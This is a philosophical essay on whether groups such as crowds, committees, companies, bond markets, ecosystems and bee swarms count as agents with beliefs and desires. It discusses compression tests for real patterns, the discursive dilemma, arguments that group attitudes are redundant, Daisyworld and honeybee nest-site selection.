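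The compression reply requires this kind of comparison with a rival description, not with the bit map. An intentional description's compression gain is the total length of the best description that mentions no beliefs or desires, minus the total length of the intentional description, counting corrections in both. Attributing a desire to the jam gives a gain slightly below zero.

A chess player's desire to win should do much better on the compression test. A critic could offer a rival description that doesn't mention desire, such as "she picks the move most likely to lead to checkmate", but this is arguably the same description in other words.

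### The shortest description

The compression reply depends on the best rival description, and there is no general method for finding it. Suppose some program could compute K for every string. You could use it to write a short program that goes through the strings in order and prints the first one whose K is above a million bits. But that program is far shorter than a million bits and outputs the string, so the string's K must be below a million bits, which is a contradiction. Therefore, no program can compute K for every string.

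In practice, people invent codes and compare their lengths, and they can rarely be sure that nobody will invent a shorter one. A critic of group agency can show that a group's supposed desires aren't needed to describe a dataset by producing a shorter code that omits them, whereas a defender can only report that nobody has found such a code yet. We can therefore be more confident that a traffic jam's supposed desires are unnecessary than that a company's are necessary.

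The choice of programming language also matters, though Suñé and Martínez point out that it changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, however long the data are. This difference hardly matters for a large enough record, but it could decide the result for a single sentence attributing a desire to a jam, since a language with a built-in command for rational agents can state desires in very few bits. It is safer to look at the corrections, because no choice of language makes the attributed desire more useful for predicting where the cars will be.

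### Millhouse's objections

Tyler Millhouse, in *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022), questions an earlier step. Dennett notices that high-level models are much simpler than low-level ones and interprets them as compressed representations of a system's fine-grained behaviour. Millhouse argues that data scientists' practice undermines this interpretation.

Some useful models do not fit the compression test. A traffic engineer might have a simple, reliable model that predicts only whether the jam will reach the north side of the ring within a minute. Nobody could reconstruct the positions of 22 cars from its answers. Predictions from the intentional stance are often like this. You can predict from Mrs Gardner's telephone call that a car will soon stop in the drive, but not which route it will take.

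According to the Santa Fe Institute's research brief on his work, Millhouse also thinks compressibility is not enough, because it leaves out the interpretation that data often require. One of Dennett's own examples, set in John Conway's Game of Life, shows why this matters. Each cell of a grid is on or off, and a single rule about its eight neighbours determines its next state. Some arrangements of cells glide across the grid, and from enough of them you could in principle build a computer that plays chess. Someone who realised what the computer was doing could predict its next move by looking for a good one, without working out the state of trillions of cells. But she would need a key for translating arrangements of cells into chess moves.

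You can find a chess game in a traffic jam if you can choose any key you like for translating the jam's positions into moves. You could record where the jam is at each second, then match the first position to the first move of a famous game, the second position to the second move, and so on. All the information about the game would come from the key. Millhouse proposes asking how hard it is to interpret the system as showing the pattern. If it really does show the pattern, a short program should be able to do the interpreting. An interpretivist can adopt this rule by adding the length of the key to the length of the intentional description.

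The chess computer also shows a problem with Kolmogorov complexity, which ignores how long a program takes to run. Given the grid's starting state and Conway's rule, a program can compute every later state without error, leaving nothing for a description in terms of chess to correct. Compared with that program, the intentional description has a compression gain of zero or less. The Martians could make the same argument about humans, using their physical description of us as the comparison.

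Dennett's point was that looking for White's best move takes far less work than following trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. Ladyman and Ross's definition takes account of this work because it uses logical depth, the number of steps that the shortest program needs to produce its output. Suñé and Martínez replace this with Kolmogorov complexity, the more usual measure, and note that the two agree in their own examples. The two differ in the chess example, so an interpretivist has good reason to limit the rival's running time, or to give it only what the interpreter can observe. Either restriction raises the question of whose limits should count, which is uncomfortably close to the problem of the thermostat that was a believer for some people and not for others. The choice makes no difference for the jam, because the wave model is quick to run and needs only the positions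 of the cars.

### Choosing the data

A description can compress only the data that somebody has decided to record. Suñé and Martínez admit that you can make any random string count as a real pattern by writing it out twice and calling the result a dataset. They reply that the data must come from actual empirical research, but leave open what exactly that requires.

Researchers also choose which data to record and which to keep. If you recorded only the direction in which the jam moved each second, "it wants to move backward" would compress the record almost perfectly. So would "it moves backward", but the desire would look far more impressive than it does when the record contains 6,600 positions. On the first day in the Nagoya stadium, the drivers were so cautious that adding cars to the circuit did not make speeds fluctuate more, so Tadaki and colleagues left out most of that day's data.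 This was sensible, but it shows that the pattern they were studying depends on how people happen to drive.

McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, thinks this kind of dependence means compression fails as a test of what is real. Suppose a structure in the world produces a pattern that compresses the data better than a bogus pattern does. Changing the other causes at work, but not the structure, can produce a second dataset that the bogus pattern compresses better, so the test gives the wrong answer. McAllister concludes that if any pattern is real, all of them are.

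A defender could answer that the bogus pattern becomes real in the second dataset, because the rearranged causes now produce it. McAllister would probably agree, since he holds that every component of a dataset has some cause. But then every pattern in the data counts as real, so an interpretivist cannot dismiss the jam's desire by saying that no real pattern corresponds to it. She can still dismiss it as redundant, because "wants to move backward" and "moves backward" pick out the same component of the data.

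Ladyman suggests a further safeguard in *Patterns All The Way Up*. Scientists usually accept that something exists when it turns up in several independent kinds of measurement, whereas Conway's game has only one kind of data, the states of the cells. The waves on the Arizona ring appeared both in the video and in the fuel readings from the cars' computers. A claim about what a company wants should likewise help to predict more than one kind of record, such as its spending as well as its announcements. Information-based measures of groups of AI models should meet the same standard, since they depend on which outputs researchers choose to log.

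## Crowds, committees and the demand for consistency

Searle's runners in the rain are harder to dismiss than a traffic jam. From "They think it is going to pour and they want to stay dry", you can predict roughly where thirty people will be a minute from now, and it is hard to find a shorter description that leaves out what anyone thinks or wants. The compression reply alone therefore does not exclude the crowd.

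However, Roelofs notes in *Joint Mental States and Quasi-Agential Groups* that a statement like this may simply summarise individuals. By contrast, saying that a court "believed the defendant did it and wanted to punish such acts harshly" can correctly explain a severe sentence even if most of the judges do not hold both attitudes.

Even when people share a goal, talk of what they want as a group may only summarize what each of them wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* retells another of Searle's examples, in which a class of business graduates has learned from Adam Smith that selfishness benefits everyone through the market's invisible hand. Each graduate sets out to help humanity by getting rich and believes that the others are doing the same. They still aren't acting together, because they aren't cooperating with each other.

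### Pettit's pretenders

Pettit gives further examples of pretenders, groups we talk about as if they were agents although they are not. People say the bond market is worried about a government's debts, or that a generation has given up on owning a home. Both remarks sum up the attitudes of many people, most of whom have never met. A less obvious pretender is a group of sunbathers who see a swimmer in trouble and together bring her ashore.

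The sunbathers do cooperate, and they seem to meet Roelofs's conditions for having joint beliefs and desires. Roelofs derives these conditions by asking why people who all want something, and all know how to get it together, might still not try. They may not know that the others want it too, like five friends who are each at home wishing they were all at the bar. They may be unable to agree on who does what, or each may hope that somebody else will do the work. None of these obstacles seems to affect the sunbathers, who can all see the swimmer, can shout to one another and are willing to get wet. Roelofs calls such groups "quasi-agential", meaning that they resemble agents in some respects but don't meet all the criteria.

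Pettit and Schweikard argue in *Joint actions and group agents* that people can act together to achieve any sort of result, but that to become a group agent they have to build a centre of attitude and agency that is consistent and rational enough. The sunbathers only wanted to save a swimmer, and they built no such centre. Once she is safe, the question of what they think as a group about anything else has no answer. It could have one if they founded a lifeguard club and had to decide which beaches to watch and how to spend the subscriptions.

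### Three kinds of rationality

List and Pettit require a group agent to have goals and representations of its own, and attitudes that meet the three standards in the rationality reply. Its attitudes should fit the evidence, so a furniture company that believes its warehouse is full should change its mind when a stocktake finds the warehouse empty. They should also fit one another, so the company should not promise to ship a thousand chairs from stock while believing that it has none. And the company should act on its attitudes, so if it wants to sell chairs and believes that it needs to order more, it should order more.

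For the few seconds it takes to reach the shelter, the crowd in the park meets all three standards. It "believes" that it is raining when it is, its "beliefs" do not conflict, and it runs. This is awkward for the rationality reply. But the crowd passes only because everybody in it agrees, so any sensible way of combining their opinions gives the same answer. The standards become harder to meet when members disagree.

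### Voting on p, q and "p and q"

Three judges have to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Let p be the proposition that there was a valid contract and q the proposition that the defendant did what it forbade. The defendant is liable only if both are true.

| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
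| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but by majority vote the court accepts p, accepts q and rejects "p and q". Legal scholars called this the doctrinal paradox, and Pettit generalised it beyond the courts as the discursive dilemma.

The dilemma need not be rare. If each judge were equally likely to hold any of the four possible combinations of views on p and q, three judges would face it 6 times in 64, or about 9% of the time. For very large groups the rate approaches 25%, because p and q each have an even chance of winning a majority, but only about a quarter of the members accept both, so the conjunction almost always loses.

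It would be natural to look for a better voting rule. List and Pettit (2001), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that none exists if the rule has to meet a few modest-looking conditions:

- It works for any combination of opinions, provided that each member's own opinions are consistent and complete.
- It gives every member equal weight.
- It treats all propositions alike, so that if two propositions have the same supporters, the group accepts both or rejects both.
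- It produces group judgments that are consistent and take a side on every question.

The table is nearly enough to prove the theorem. Two judges accept p, two accept q, and two accept "not both". If a rule gives the judges equal weight and treats propositions alike, its verdict on each proposition can depend only on how many judges accept it, so it must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting all three is a contradiction. Rejecting them also leads to one, because the group has to take the opposite side each time and so holds that p is false, that q is false and that both are true. Any larger group with an odd number of members can split in the same way. In a group of five, for example, two members could accept both p and q, one only p, one only q and one neither. In a group with an even number of members, a tie on p is enough to produce a contradiction, because p and "not p" then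 have equal support.

### Ways out of the dilemma

A group that wants consistent judgments therefore has to give up one of the conditions. It could let one member decide everything, which gives up equal weight. Or it could accept a proposition only when more than two thirds of the members do. Then it could never accept p, q and "not both" together, because if fewer than a third of the members rejected each one, at least one member would accept all three, which no consistent person does. But the group would often have no opinion. In the judges' case, it would have none about p, q or the defendant's liability.

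The premise-based procedure is the method that matters most for group agency. The judges vote on p and on q, but not on liability. Since a majority accepts each premise, the court finds the defendant liable, although two of the three judges think this is wrong. The procedure keeps the court consistent by treating premises and conclusions differently. It also gives judges a reason to vote tactically. Judge B, who wants the defendant to win, could secure that result by voting against p despite believing it.

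A crowd has no such procedure, which can make it harder to predict. Suppose the park has a bandstand and a clump of trees. Ann thinks the bandstand is nearer and wants the nearer shelter, so she runs to the bandstand. Ben agrees that it is nearer but runs to the trees because he wants to keep an eye on his bicycle, which is leaning against one of them. Carl wants the nearer shelter but thinks it is the trees, so he runs there too. Most of them believe the bandstand is nearer, and most want the nearer shelter, but most run to the trees. An interpreter who attributed the majority belief and the majority desire to the crowd would wrongly predict that it would run to the bandstand, so she would do better to predict what each person will do separately.

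The example suggests how the rationality reply applies to the original crowd. "It wants to stay dry" predicted the crowd's behavior because the rain made its members agree, but it gives an interpreter no basis for attributing more to the crowd. Once she adds beliefs and desires that members do not all share, her predictions may fail even though every member is behaving sensibly.

Committees also have to stay consistent over time. A tennis club might be able to afford any two of three things, but not all three: keeping its fees down, resurfacing the courts and subsidising the bar. Three equal factions each favour a different pair. The club votes in spring to keep fees down, in summer to resurface the courts and in autumn to go on subsidising the bar, by two to one each time. No member wanted all three, but the club is now committed to them and will run out of money. To avoid this, it has to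 overrule the autumn majority or reopen an earlier decision. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, argues that any group with declared purposes will face the dilemma and has to resolve it by imposing reason on the group as a whole.

An outside interpreter doesn't have to attend the club's meetings to check whether it is consistent, since its announcements and spending are outward behaviour. If it has kept fees down and resurfaced the courts, she can predict that the club will end the bar subsidy. She can use the rationality constraint without being a functionalist.

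### Does a consistent group have a mind?

A premise-based procedure can even lead a group to a conclusion that none of its members holds. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, three colleagues travelling to a conference in Chicago are deciding whether to take the train from the airport. They will take it only if it is safe enough, quick enough and scenic enough. Each colleague thinks the train fails a different condition, so all three would decide against it. But two of the three accept each premise, so by voting on the premises the group decides to take the train.

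Pettit takes cases like this as evidence that some groups have minds of their own. If a group's view were always a summary of its members' views, there would be no reason to credit the group with a mind of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the worry that if the colleagues board the train because each of them intends the group to be consistent, then their individual attitudes do explain the result, once we include their attitudes about the group. This is a form of the redundancy challenge, and the discursive dilemma does not answer it. The train example does show that you cannot find out a group's conclusion just by asking each member for theirs.

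### When consistency comes cheap

A system with hardly any attitudes can easily meet the rationality constraint. McCarthy's thermostat holds only one of its three beliefs at a time, so its beliefs never conflict. It also responds to the evidence and acts on its beliefs, so it meets List and Pettit's three standards of rationality better than most people do.

Consistency is impressive only when a group has had many chances to be inconsistent. Suppose a committee rules on some independent premises and on ten separate conclusions, each of which those premises settle one way or the other. A committee that tossed a coin for every ruling would have one chance in 1,024 of being consistent. With a single conclusion the chance would be one in two, and with none the committee could not be inconsistent. An interpretivist can therefore ask that a group's attitudes be numerous and connected as well as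 consistent, which is a reasonable way to understand Dennett's demand that the predictions be voluminous.

That excludes the thermostat, but the bond market is harder to exclude. Its prices respond to news within seconds. They also tend to be consistent with one another, though no trader is trying to make them so. If the price of a two-year bond is out of line with the rates at which people will lend for this year and for next, a trader can buy whatever is underpriced, sell whatever is overpriced and keep the difference. Trades like this bring the prices back into line. So the market, which has no constitution or chair, has many connected "beliefs" and keeps them more consistent than many committees do.

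The market does worse on the requirement that attitudes lead to action. Commentators who say that it punishes a reckless government by charging more for loans are counting one event as both belief and action, because the higher rate is the same price movement that was supposed to show that the market was worried. The traders who sell are trying to avoid losses, and explaining the prices doesn't seem to require giving the market a goal of its own.

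### When consistency asks too much

Taken strictly, the rationality constraint would also disqualify most people. A careful historian believes every sentence in her new book, but she also believes that a book of that length must contain a mistake. These beliefs cannot all be true, yet she would be less reasonable if she stopped believing the sentences or stopped expecting a mistake. It is often unclear how to apply the test to animals. A dog that hears the lead jingle and runs to the door responds to evidence and acts on what it wants, but we cannot ask it to judge p, q and "p and q".

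Disorganised firms are the hardest case for the reply because they look so much like the crowds it is supposed to exclude. In such a firm, the sales department may promise delivery in a week although the factory has told head office that it needs a month, and the budget may be based on a price rise that the marketing department has ruled out. Yet customers and courts still treat the firm as an agent, and we can predict that it will chase unpaid invoices.

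Pettit and Schweikard ask only for consistency "in adequate measure", and Dennett starts from perfect rationality and lowers the standard as needed. Neither formula sets a minimum. If we lower the standard far enough for the firm to count as an agent, a crowd with a few conflicting majorities may count as one too.

A better way to distinguish a firm from a generation of voters is to look at what happens when an inconsistency causes trouble. If the firm's salespeople make promises that its factory can't meet, customers will complain until somebody at the firm changes the promises or the production schedule. If most of a generation tells pollsters that it wants lower taxes, most that it wants higher spending, and most that it wants a smaller deficit, individual respondents may reconsider, but nobody has the job of reconciling the three majorities. The firm can be badly inconsistent on any given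 day and still count as an agent, provided it tends to fix the inconsistencies that get in its way. An interpreter can observe this from outside, but she has to follow the firm through changing circumstances, so she is relying partly on the robustness reply.

Pettit offers a narrower way to recognise such groups in *How to Tell if a Group Is an Agent*. He distinguishes evidence that a system interacts with its impersonal environment from evidence that it interacts with others as persons do. Either kind can help show that a human being is an agent, but Pettit argues that only the personal kind is enough in practice for groups. We recognise a firm as an agent because it can make a contract with us and we can hold it to its word, whereas nobody can hold the bond market to a commitment. This fits how people ordinarily identify group agents. But it is a claim about evidence, so a group that pursued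 its goals without ever dealing with outsiders might still be an agent we had failed to notice.

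## Companies, navies and whether the group level adds predictions

A firm can sign a contract and honour it, but it acts only through people with their own beliefs and desires. A sceptic can therefore ask whether ascribing beliefs to the firm helps us predict anything it will do that we could not predict from its managers' beliefs and desires.

*Organizations as true believers* (Tollefsen 2002) gives two examples to show that groups can be believers. In the first, petrol prices rise and we want to predict how the Ford Motor Company will respond. We assume that Ford wants to avoid losing money on its large vehicles and believes that people are less likely to buy them when fuel is expensive, so we predict that it will discount them. In the second, we explain why the Navy fired at some ships during a blockade. We can do this by reading its published rules of engagement, which set out the conditions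 under which it fires at anyone it believes to have hostile intent.

The interpreter doesn't need to have met anyone at Ford or in the Navy. Strohmaier notes that Tollefsen thinks she can predict how the company will respond to fuel prices while ignoring what individual managers do. In *Collective intentionality and the social sciences* (2002), Tollefsen argues that we miss "real patterns of social behavior" if we explain the social world only through the attitudes of individuals.

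### The car and its driver

The philosopher Anthony Quinton held that saying a group believes something is shorthand for saying that most of its members believe it. Someone who agrees can accept interpretivism about people and still reject Tollefsen's conclusion by asking whose behaviour we are predicting.

When you drive behind another car, you can predict that it will stop at a red light and slow down in heavy traffic. You do not conclude that the car has beliefs about traffic lights, because you are really predicting the driver. The sceptic generalises this into a target condition. Under this condition, if we can predict one system's behaviour but a distinct system is responsible for it, we are really predicting the second system. Ford's executives set its prices, and senior officers decide when the Navy fires. If they are like the driver, Tollefsen's examples show only that executives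 and officers have beliefs.

Whether the condition rules out companies depends on what counts as a "distinct" system. Executives are part of the company, whereas a driver is not part of the car. If a part can count as a distinct system, the condition also casts doubt on whether people are agents, since a person's brain is responsible for what the person does. Few of us would conclude that only the brain, and not the person, wants an umbrella.

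Tollefsen's defenders can also point out that Ford's attitudes outlast its executives. One executive may support the discount to protect profits and another to protect a bonus, yet the prediction still works if both have left by the next time petrol prices rise. But you can also predict that a car will stop at a red light whoever is driving, even though only the driver sees the light. Turnover is better evidence when the attitude that survives is one the new executives wouldn't have formed anyway. A shared car doesn't keep heading for its previous driver's destination, but a company that has spent five years developing an electric van may well carry on after the executive who proposed it has left, even if the successor would never have started the project.

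### Nothing left to predict

In the second objection, the sceptic grants that we can apply the intentional stance to a group directly, but denies that doing so adds predictive power, which is the requirement Dennett used to exclude the lectern. The sceptic argues that to predict what a group will do, we first have to make assumptions about what its members believe and want. If we know that Ford's executives want to protect its profits and expect large vehicles to sell badly, we already know that a discount is likely. Ascribing the same attitudes to Ford adds nothing to the prediction. This predictive power challenge is a version of the redundancy challenge.

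We probably do not always have to start with the members. Someone who has read the rules of engagement can predict how a lieutenant she has never heard of will respond to an approaching boat. If she expects Ford to discount its large vehicles, she can also predict that its regional managers will send new price lists to dealers. In both cases she works out the members' behaviour from the group's attitudes. The sceptic may answer that she is assuming officers generally follow the rules. She is, but she cannot use that assumption to predict the lieutenant's response without also knowing what the rules require.

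Tollefsen's approach has more trouble with groups that have no hierarchy or published rules, such as a housing cooperative that decides everything by consensus. If we know nothing about what its members want, we probably cannot predict whether the cooperative will install solar panels, so interpretivism gives us no reason to call it a believer. If we do know what they want, we can make the prediction from that.

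### When no member holds the group's view

Defenders of group agency often appeal to cases in which a group's view differs from that of every member, like the three colleagues who take the train although each would have decided against it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes politicians who vote for a ban that none of them personally supports, because their constituents demand it. A hiring committee can also compromise on a candidate whom no member thinks is the best. Some members rank the candidates B, A, C and the others rank them C, A, B, so they appoint A.

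A sceptic can say that the committee has only settled on A and does not believe that A is the best candidate. Some philosophers say more generally that groups accept propositions for practical purposes but do not believe them. The distinction matters to whether groups have beliefs in the strict sense, but it matters less to whether they are agents, because we would predict the letter offering A the job from either attitude. We often cannot tell the two apart from a person's behaviour either. Someone who turns left on the way to the bank may believe that the bank is on the left or may just be accepting it for now.

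The sceptic can also look for a different attitude in the members. Suppose no officer personally thinks the Navy should fire at a certain ship, but the rules require it and the Navy fires. The officers presumably believe they should follow the rules, and that belief explains the gunfire. *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) makes a related argument against List and Pettit, who infer from cases of disagreement that facts about a group cannot readily be reduced to facts about its members. A group's belief may depend in a fairly simple way on its members' attitudes to the same proposition, if those attitudes are weaker than personal belief. Each of the three colleagues, for instance, might be willing to let "we should take the train" stand as the group's view. The paper's title suggests one could accept this and still think group agents are real.

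We could not have predicted the gunfire from a survey of the officers' personal opinions alone. This answer succeeds by also counting the rules they are committed to following as knowledge about the members. Tollefsen used these same rules to interpret the Navy, so the description of the officers now includes the group-level information.

### Members who vote strategically

Moen argues in *Redundant Group Agency* that group-level predictions are often wrong, which is a more serious charge than redundancy. In his example, a three-member political party must decide whether to support policies to reduce greenhouse-gas emissions. It votes on two premises, that emissions cause global warming and that if they do, the party should support the policies. All three members, A, B and C, believe the first premise, but B and C reject the second. B and C vote against the first premise as well to make sure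 that the party opposes the policies, so the party ends up denying something that all its members believe.

An interpreter who treated the party as a rational agent would have expected it to accept the evidence about warming. To find out why it did not, she would have to look at the members' reasons for voting as they did. The party also violates List and Pettit's requirement that a group's attitudes fit the evidence.

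B and C did not need to lie, since they already outvote A on the second premise. Moen suggests they might do so anyway in case somebody changes sides. They would have a stronger incentive to lie if the party voted on three premises: that emissions cause warming, that the policies are affordable and that they are fair. Suppose B doubts only that the policies are affordable and C doubts only that they are fair. If everyone votes honestly, each premise passes and the party has to support policies that two of its three members oppose. B and C can prevent this by both denying that emissions cause warming.

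List and Pettit address strategic voting by looking for procedures that give members no reason to lie, and they suggest that members might come to care more about the premises and less about the outcome. Moen replies that no known way of organising a group reliably gives members a reason to be honest when the propositions are logically connected, and that List and Pettit therefore rely on idealised people. In *Eliminating Group Agency* (2021), Moen goes further and argues that we should eliminate group agency from social explanations because it obscures the strategic interaction among members.

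The force of Moen's objection depends on how often members vote this way and on whether the result is as unpredictable as he thinks. He offers models of voting but doesn't count real votes. When a party opposes climate policy and denies climate science, an interpreter who has heard the denial can predict that the party will vote against a carbon tax and play down the next scientific report. Wishful thinking would serve as the special explanation that Dennett requires for a false belief.

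Moen considers Linda, an individual who behaves like the party. She denies that emissions cause warming because she wants to keep consuming as much as she does now. Moen argues that the cases differ because Linda has no smaller agents inside her who misreport their views. He is probably right that she has none, but that is a fact about her inner workings. If Linda and the party are equally predictable from the outside, an interpretivist has no obvious reason to count one as a believer and not the other.

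I think another of Moen's examples favours group agency. A group gives one set of experts the right to rule on p and another the right to rule on "if p then q". The first set accepts p but rejects the conditional, while the second accepts the conditional but rejects p. Every expert rejects q, yet the group's procedure commits it to q. Moen counts this as a failure of prediction, because we would expect a group to share a belief on which all its competent members agree. But an interpreter who has read the two rulings would correctly predict that the group will adopt q, whereas someone who had only asked the experts about q would predict the opposite.

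### Two committees with the same members

Even if we know what every member thinks, we may not know which group holds the view. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells an example from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert. A company sets up one committee to write a dress code and another to assess its new phone system, and by coincidence they have the same members. All the members think spandex is unsuitable for the office, and they all know that they agree. The dress code committee may believe that spandex is unsuitable while the phone committee has no view. We would expect any ban on spandex to come from the dress code committee.

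Before discussing the two committees that dissolve at once, Strohmaier gives simpler cases in which the committees also share members. In one, the members send their department an unsigned invitation to the pub. In another, they hide alarm clocks that will disrupt lectures. The same people do the same things whether the teaching committee or the public engagement committee intended it, so an observer cannot tell which committee was responsible. An interpretivist can reply that the responsible committee would admit it if somebody threatened its members with dismissal. Strohmaier therefore needs committees that cease to exist before anyone can question them.

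He also rejects the suggestion that there was only ever one group, because the teaching committee has duties that the other committee lacks. A functionalist can tell the committees apart by what their members said at the meeting. She might say, for instance, that each intention is linked to the members' idea of the committee they were deciding for.

Gilbert's example shows that a list of the members' opinions leaves something out. But Strohmaier's examples suggest that we sometimes have to add what the members said to one another, which gives the sceptic some support. If an interpretivist has to consult a committee's members to tell which committee acted, she cannot easily claim that she could have ignored them.

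### Would people be redundant too?

If knowing enough about the parts makes the whole redundant, then people may be redundant once we know enough about their neurons. List and Pettit draw this parallel in a passage quoted in Spiegel's *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (2026). They argue that we are justified in talking about what a person thinks because it is so hard to predict the person from neurons, and that the same applies to a group and its members.

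Spiegel replies that we have some indications that minds exist in addition to neurons, whereas talk of group agents is merely convenient. The laws of thermodynamics are simpler than a statistical account of the particles in a gas, but physicists can reduce them to that account. Spiegel expects that researchers could in principle describe group behaviour in terms of individuals too, even if the description were very complicated. But a gas has a temperature even though the motion of its particles explains it, so reducing a group's attitudes to those of its members would not by itself show that the group has none.

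List and Pettit concede that we explain both groups and their members in terms of beliefs and desires, but do not explain neurons that way. The predictive power challenge is about what a group's attitudes add once we have interpreted its members, and nobody can interpret a neuron. So the challenge, as stated, does not show that a person's attitudes are redundant.

It is less clear why this difference should matter if the issue is prediction. Dennett replied to Nozick that the Martians would miss what all the different ways of placing the same order had in common. A defender of group agency can say the same about Ford. Its executives could agree on the discount by email or at a meeting, and for many combinations of motives, but in every case Ford would be discounting its large vehicles. A sceptic who accepts this answer for brokers but not for Ford seems to assume that nothing made of agents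 can itself be an agent. That assumption would need a separate argument, since it does not follow from any failure of prediction.

### Excluding crowds without excluding companies

Let A be what a group does, M what we know about its members and G the attitudes we ascribe to the group. The group's attitudes add nothing to our prediction if

P(A | M, G) = P(A | M),

which means that learning G does not change the probability we give to A once we know M.

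If M includes everything the members think, including their views about the group and its rules, the equation holds for the runners in the rain, as a critic of interpretivism would want, but it probably holds for Ford and the Navy as well. If M includes only what an outsider can easily find out, Ford's attitudes may improve the prediction, but so may the bond market's supposed worries, since nobody can interview all the traders. The test may therefore be unable to include companies without also including some of Pettit's pretenders.

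The compression test partly solves the problem. Suñé and Martínez call a pattern dispensable only if a simpler one predicts just as well, so an enormous description of the members would not make the group pattern dispensable, even if it predicted equally well. An interpretivist can ask whether a short description of the members would be enough. For the runners, "they all want to stay dry" is enough, and it is as short as "the crowd wants to stay dry". For the bond market, "most traders expect the government to have trouble repaying" is often enough. But a full account of what hundreds of Ford managers think would be far longer than a statement of Ford's goals.

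Tollefsen's own example does not clearly pass this test. The sentence "Ford's executives want it to make money and expect large vehicles to sell badly" is also short and predicts the discount equally well. To show that Ford's attitudes save anything, we would need a longer record, including plans that survived several changes of management and decisions that most of the people involved opposed. A large company may well have such a record, but a restaurant chain that always does what its owner wants does not. Moen notes that a group governed by a dictator would not count as an agent in its own right, because its attitudes reduce to the dictator's. The restaurant chain would fail for the same reason, even though its suppliers and the courts deal with it much as they deal with Ford.

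## Ecosystems, honeybee swarms and the response to disturbance

Ford's managers have beliefs of their own, so sceptics can ask what Ford's beliefs add to theirs. Nobody thinks a daisy has beliefs, and a honeybee that has inspected only one hollow tree can hardly think that it is better than another. So if a meadow or a swarm behaves as though it had a goal, we cannot easily dismiss the goal as a summary of what the members think. Some ecosystems and swarms also recover from interference, which makes them a good test of the robustness reply.

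### Black and white daisies

In the 1970s James Lovelock and Lynn Margulis proposed the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that living things help to keep the Earth habitable. Critics objected that organisms would need foresight to do this. Lovelock imagined a planet to show that they would not need it, as Wood, Ackland and colleagues (2008) recount in *Daisyworld*.

Daisyworld is a grey planet whose sun slowly brightens. Bare ground reflects half of the light that falls on it, black daisies a quarter and white daisies three quarters. In *Biological homeostasis of the global environment*, Watson and Lovelock (1983) let both kinds grow at the rate

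β = 1 − 0.003265 × (22.5 − T)<sup>2</sup>,

where T is the temperature in degrees Celsius at the spot where the daisies stand. Growth is fastest at 22.5°C and stops at 5°C and 40°C.

Suppose the sun is dim and there are a few black daisies and a few white ones. The black daisies absorb more light than the ground around them, so they are warmer and spread faster. As they spread, the whole planet absorbs more light and warms up. Once the black patches are hotter than 22.5°C, further warming slows their growth, but it still helps the white daisies, which are cooler. The white daisies then spread and reflect more light, which stops the warming. If the sun brightens, the white daisies take over more ground from the black ones, and the planet reflects most of the extra light.

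Black and white daisies can coexist in a steady state only if they grow at the same rate. Because the growth curve is symmetrical about 22.5°C, the black patches must then be as far above that temperature as the white patches are below it. With Watson and Lovelock's figures, the black patches settle at 27.5°C and the white ones at 17.5°C, however bright the sun is. If the planet is disturbed, the daisies restore these temperatures, although no part of Daisyworld sets a target temperature.

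According to Wood and colleagues, both colours of daisy survive when the sun's output is between 0.75 and 1.38 times its standard value. As the sun brightens across that range, the planet would warm from about 6°C to about 52°C without daisies, but with them it cools from about 26°C to about 20°C. It cools because cool white daisies cover more of the planet as the sun gets brighter.

Above a luminosity of 1.38 there are no black daisies left to replace, so the planet warms as the sun brightens. In Watson and Lovelock's equations, the white daisies also die out at about 1.56, and the temperature jumps from roughly 31°C to 62°C. Daisies cannot return until the sun dims to about 1.2, because the bare planet absorbs more light and is too hot for them to spread. This collapse does not rule out Daisyworld being an agent, since people also regulate their temperature only within limits, and cooling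 does not revive someone who has died from overheating.

### Clouds over the black daisies

Watson and Lovelock then changed the feedback by supposing that warm air rising from the black daisies formed white clouds above them, so that black daisies now cooled the planet. The white daisies died out, but the black ones went on stabilising the temperature by themselves. It looks as if the planet has replaced one means of regulation with another.

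The less impressive explanation is that daisies grow more slowly as the temperature moves away from 22.5°C in either direction. Whether the daisies warm or cool the planet, they eventually reach a point where more daisies would mean slower growth, and they stop spreading. Daisies that cool the planet tend to overshoot, and Wood and colleagues describe how white daisies on their own settle below their best temperature.

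With the clouds in place, the overshoot is large. When the sun's output is 1, the equations give a planetary temperature of roughly 3°C, down from about 23°C. The black daisies are at about 11°C and grow at little more than half their top speed. If we had ascribed to Daisyworld a desire to keep its daisies comfortable, we would have predicted this badly. We expect an agent to keep its goal when it has to change its means, but on Daisyworld the temperature we took for the goal changes along with the mechanism.

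### How a swarm chooses a home

When a honeybee colony outgrows its hive, the mother queen and about half of the workers leave and cluster nearby, usually on a branch. Several hundred scouts search for cavities. A scout that finds a suitable one returns to the surface of the cluster and performs a waggle dance that indicates the site's direction and distance. Other scouts follow the dance, inspect the cavity and may dance for it too.

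The biologist Thomas Seeley and colleagues studied this process on Appledore Island in Maine, which has so few trees that the bees depend on boxes put out by researchers. In *Nest-site selection in honey bees*, Seeley and Buhrman (2001) first established that bees prefer a 40-litre box with a small entrance but will accept a 15-litre box if nothing better is available. The researchers then offered each of five swarms one large box and four small ones. Four of the swarms chose the large box, which would happen less than 1% of the time if they chose at random. In two of these trials, the scouts found the large box about four hours after they had found a small one. The fifth swarm's scouts also found the large box, but for some reason they hardly danced for it, and the swarm chose a small one.

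Scouts dance more for better sites. In one swarm, the average dance for a large box lasted 85 seconds and contained about 38 waggle runs, compared with 46 seconds and 14 runs for a small one. Seeley and Buhrman swapped the sizes of the two boxes halfway through, so the difference was not due to location.

No bee has to compare the sites. *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study of Collective Intelligence in Human Teams* reports that most bees in a swarm never visit any of them, and most scouts visit only one. The judgment that the large box is the best of the five therefore need not belong to any individual bee, and polling the scouts would not reveal it.

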